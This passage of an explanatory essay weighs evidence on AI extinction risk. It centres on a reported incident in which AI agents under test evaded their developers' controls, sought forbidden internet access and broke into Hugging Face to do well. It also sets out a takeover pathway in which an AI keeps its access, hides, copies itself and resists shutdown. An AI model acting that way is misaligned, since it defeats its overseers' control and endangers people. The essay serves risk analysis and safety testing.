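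These reports are convincing partly because the organisations behind them have different incentives. OpenAI had reason to play the incident down and METR's donors worry about AI risk, yet their accounts are consistent. The institute is a government body with no product to sell. The three aren't completely independent, since METR lists the institute among its supporters and presumably relied on OpenAI's records, but the institute ran its own tests.

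So people who said in 2023 that AI systems might get around their developers' controls were right, and it happened sooner than most researchers expected. In that year's survey, 82 percent thought it likely that some leading AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals by 2043. Of the eleven traits in the question, respondents rated taking actions to gain power the least likely. Arguments that AI could cause human extinction depend heavily on that trait, and the July incident is ambiguous evidence for it. The agents sought internet access they weren't supposed to have, which is a small kind of power, but apparently they did so to do well in the test.

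Van Erven's objection also holds in part, because the incidents show how people can lose control of a test but not how AI could kill everybody. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, has admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", CityNews reported. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, still dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi" and says they help AI companies recruit.

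Others now see much more danger. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

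A simple calculation shows why people who see the same events can still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose extinction requires AI systems first to get around their developers' controls and then to kill everyone. In 2023 a worried researcher and a sceptic might both have given the first step a 30 percent chance. If the researcher gave the second step a 10 percent chance once the first had happened, and the sceptic gave it 0.1 percent, their estimates of extinction were 3 percent and 0.03 percent. After the break-in both should treat the first step as nearly certain, so their estimates more than triple, to about 10 percent and 0.1 percent, but still differ by a factor of 100.

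Almost all of the remaining disagreement is about the second step, where there is little direct evidence. An AI system would have to keep its access after people noticed, acquire far more resources, and find a way to kill on a huge scale that humans couldn't stop. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did none of this. Researchers can safely test parts of this step in closed simulations, by checking whether a system that gets out copies itself, hides or resists being shut down. If newer models never did any of these across a series of simulations, that would be good news, whoever paid for the tests.
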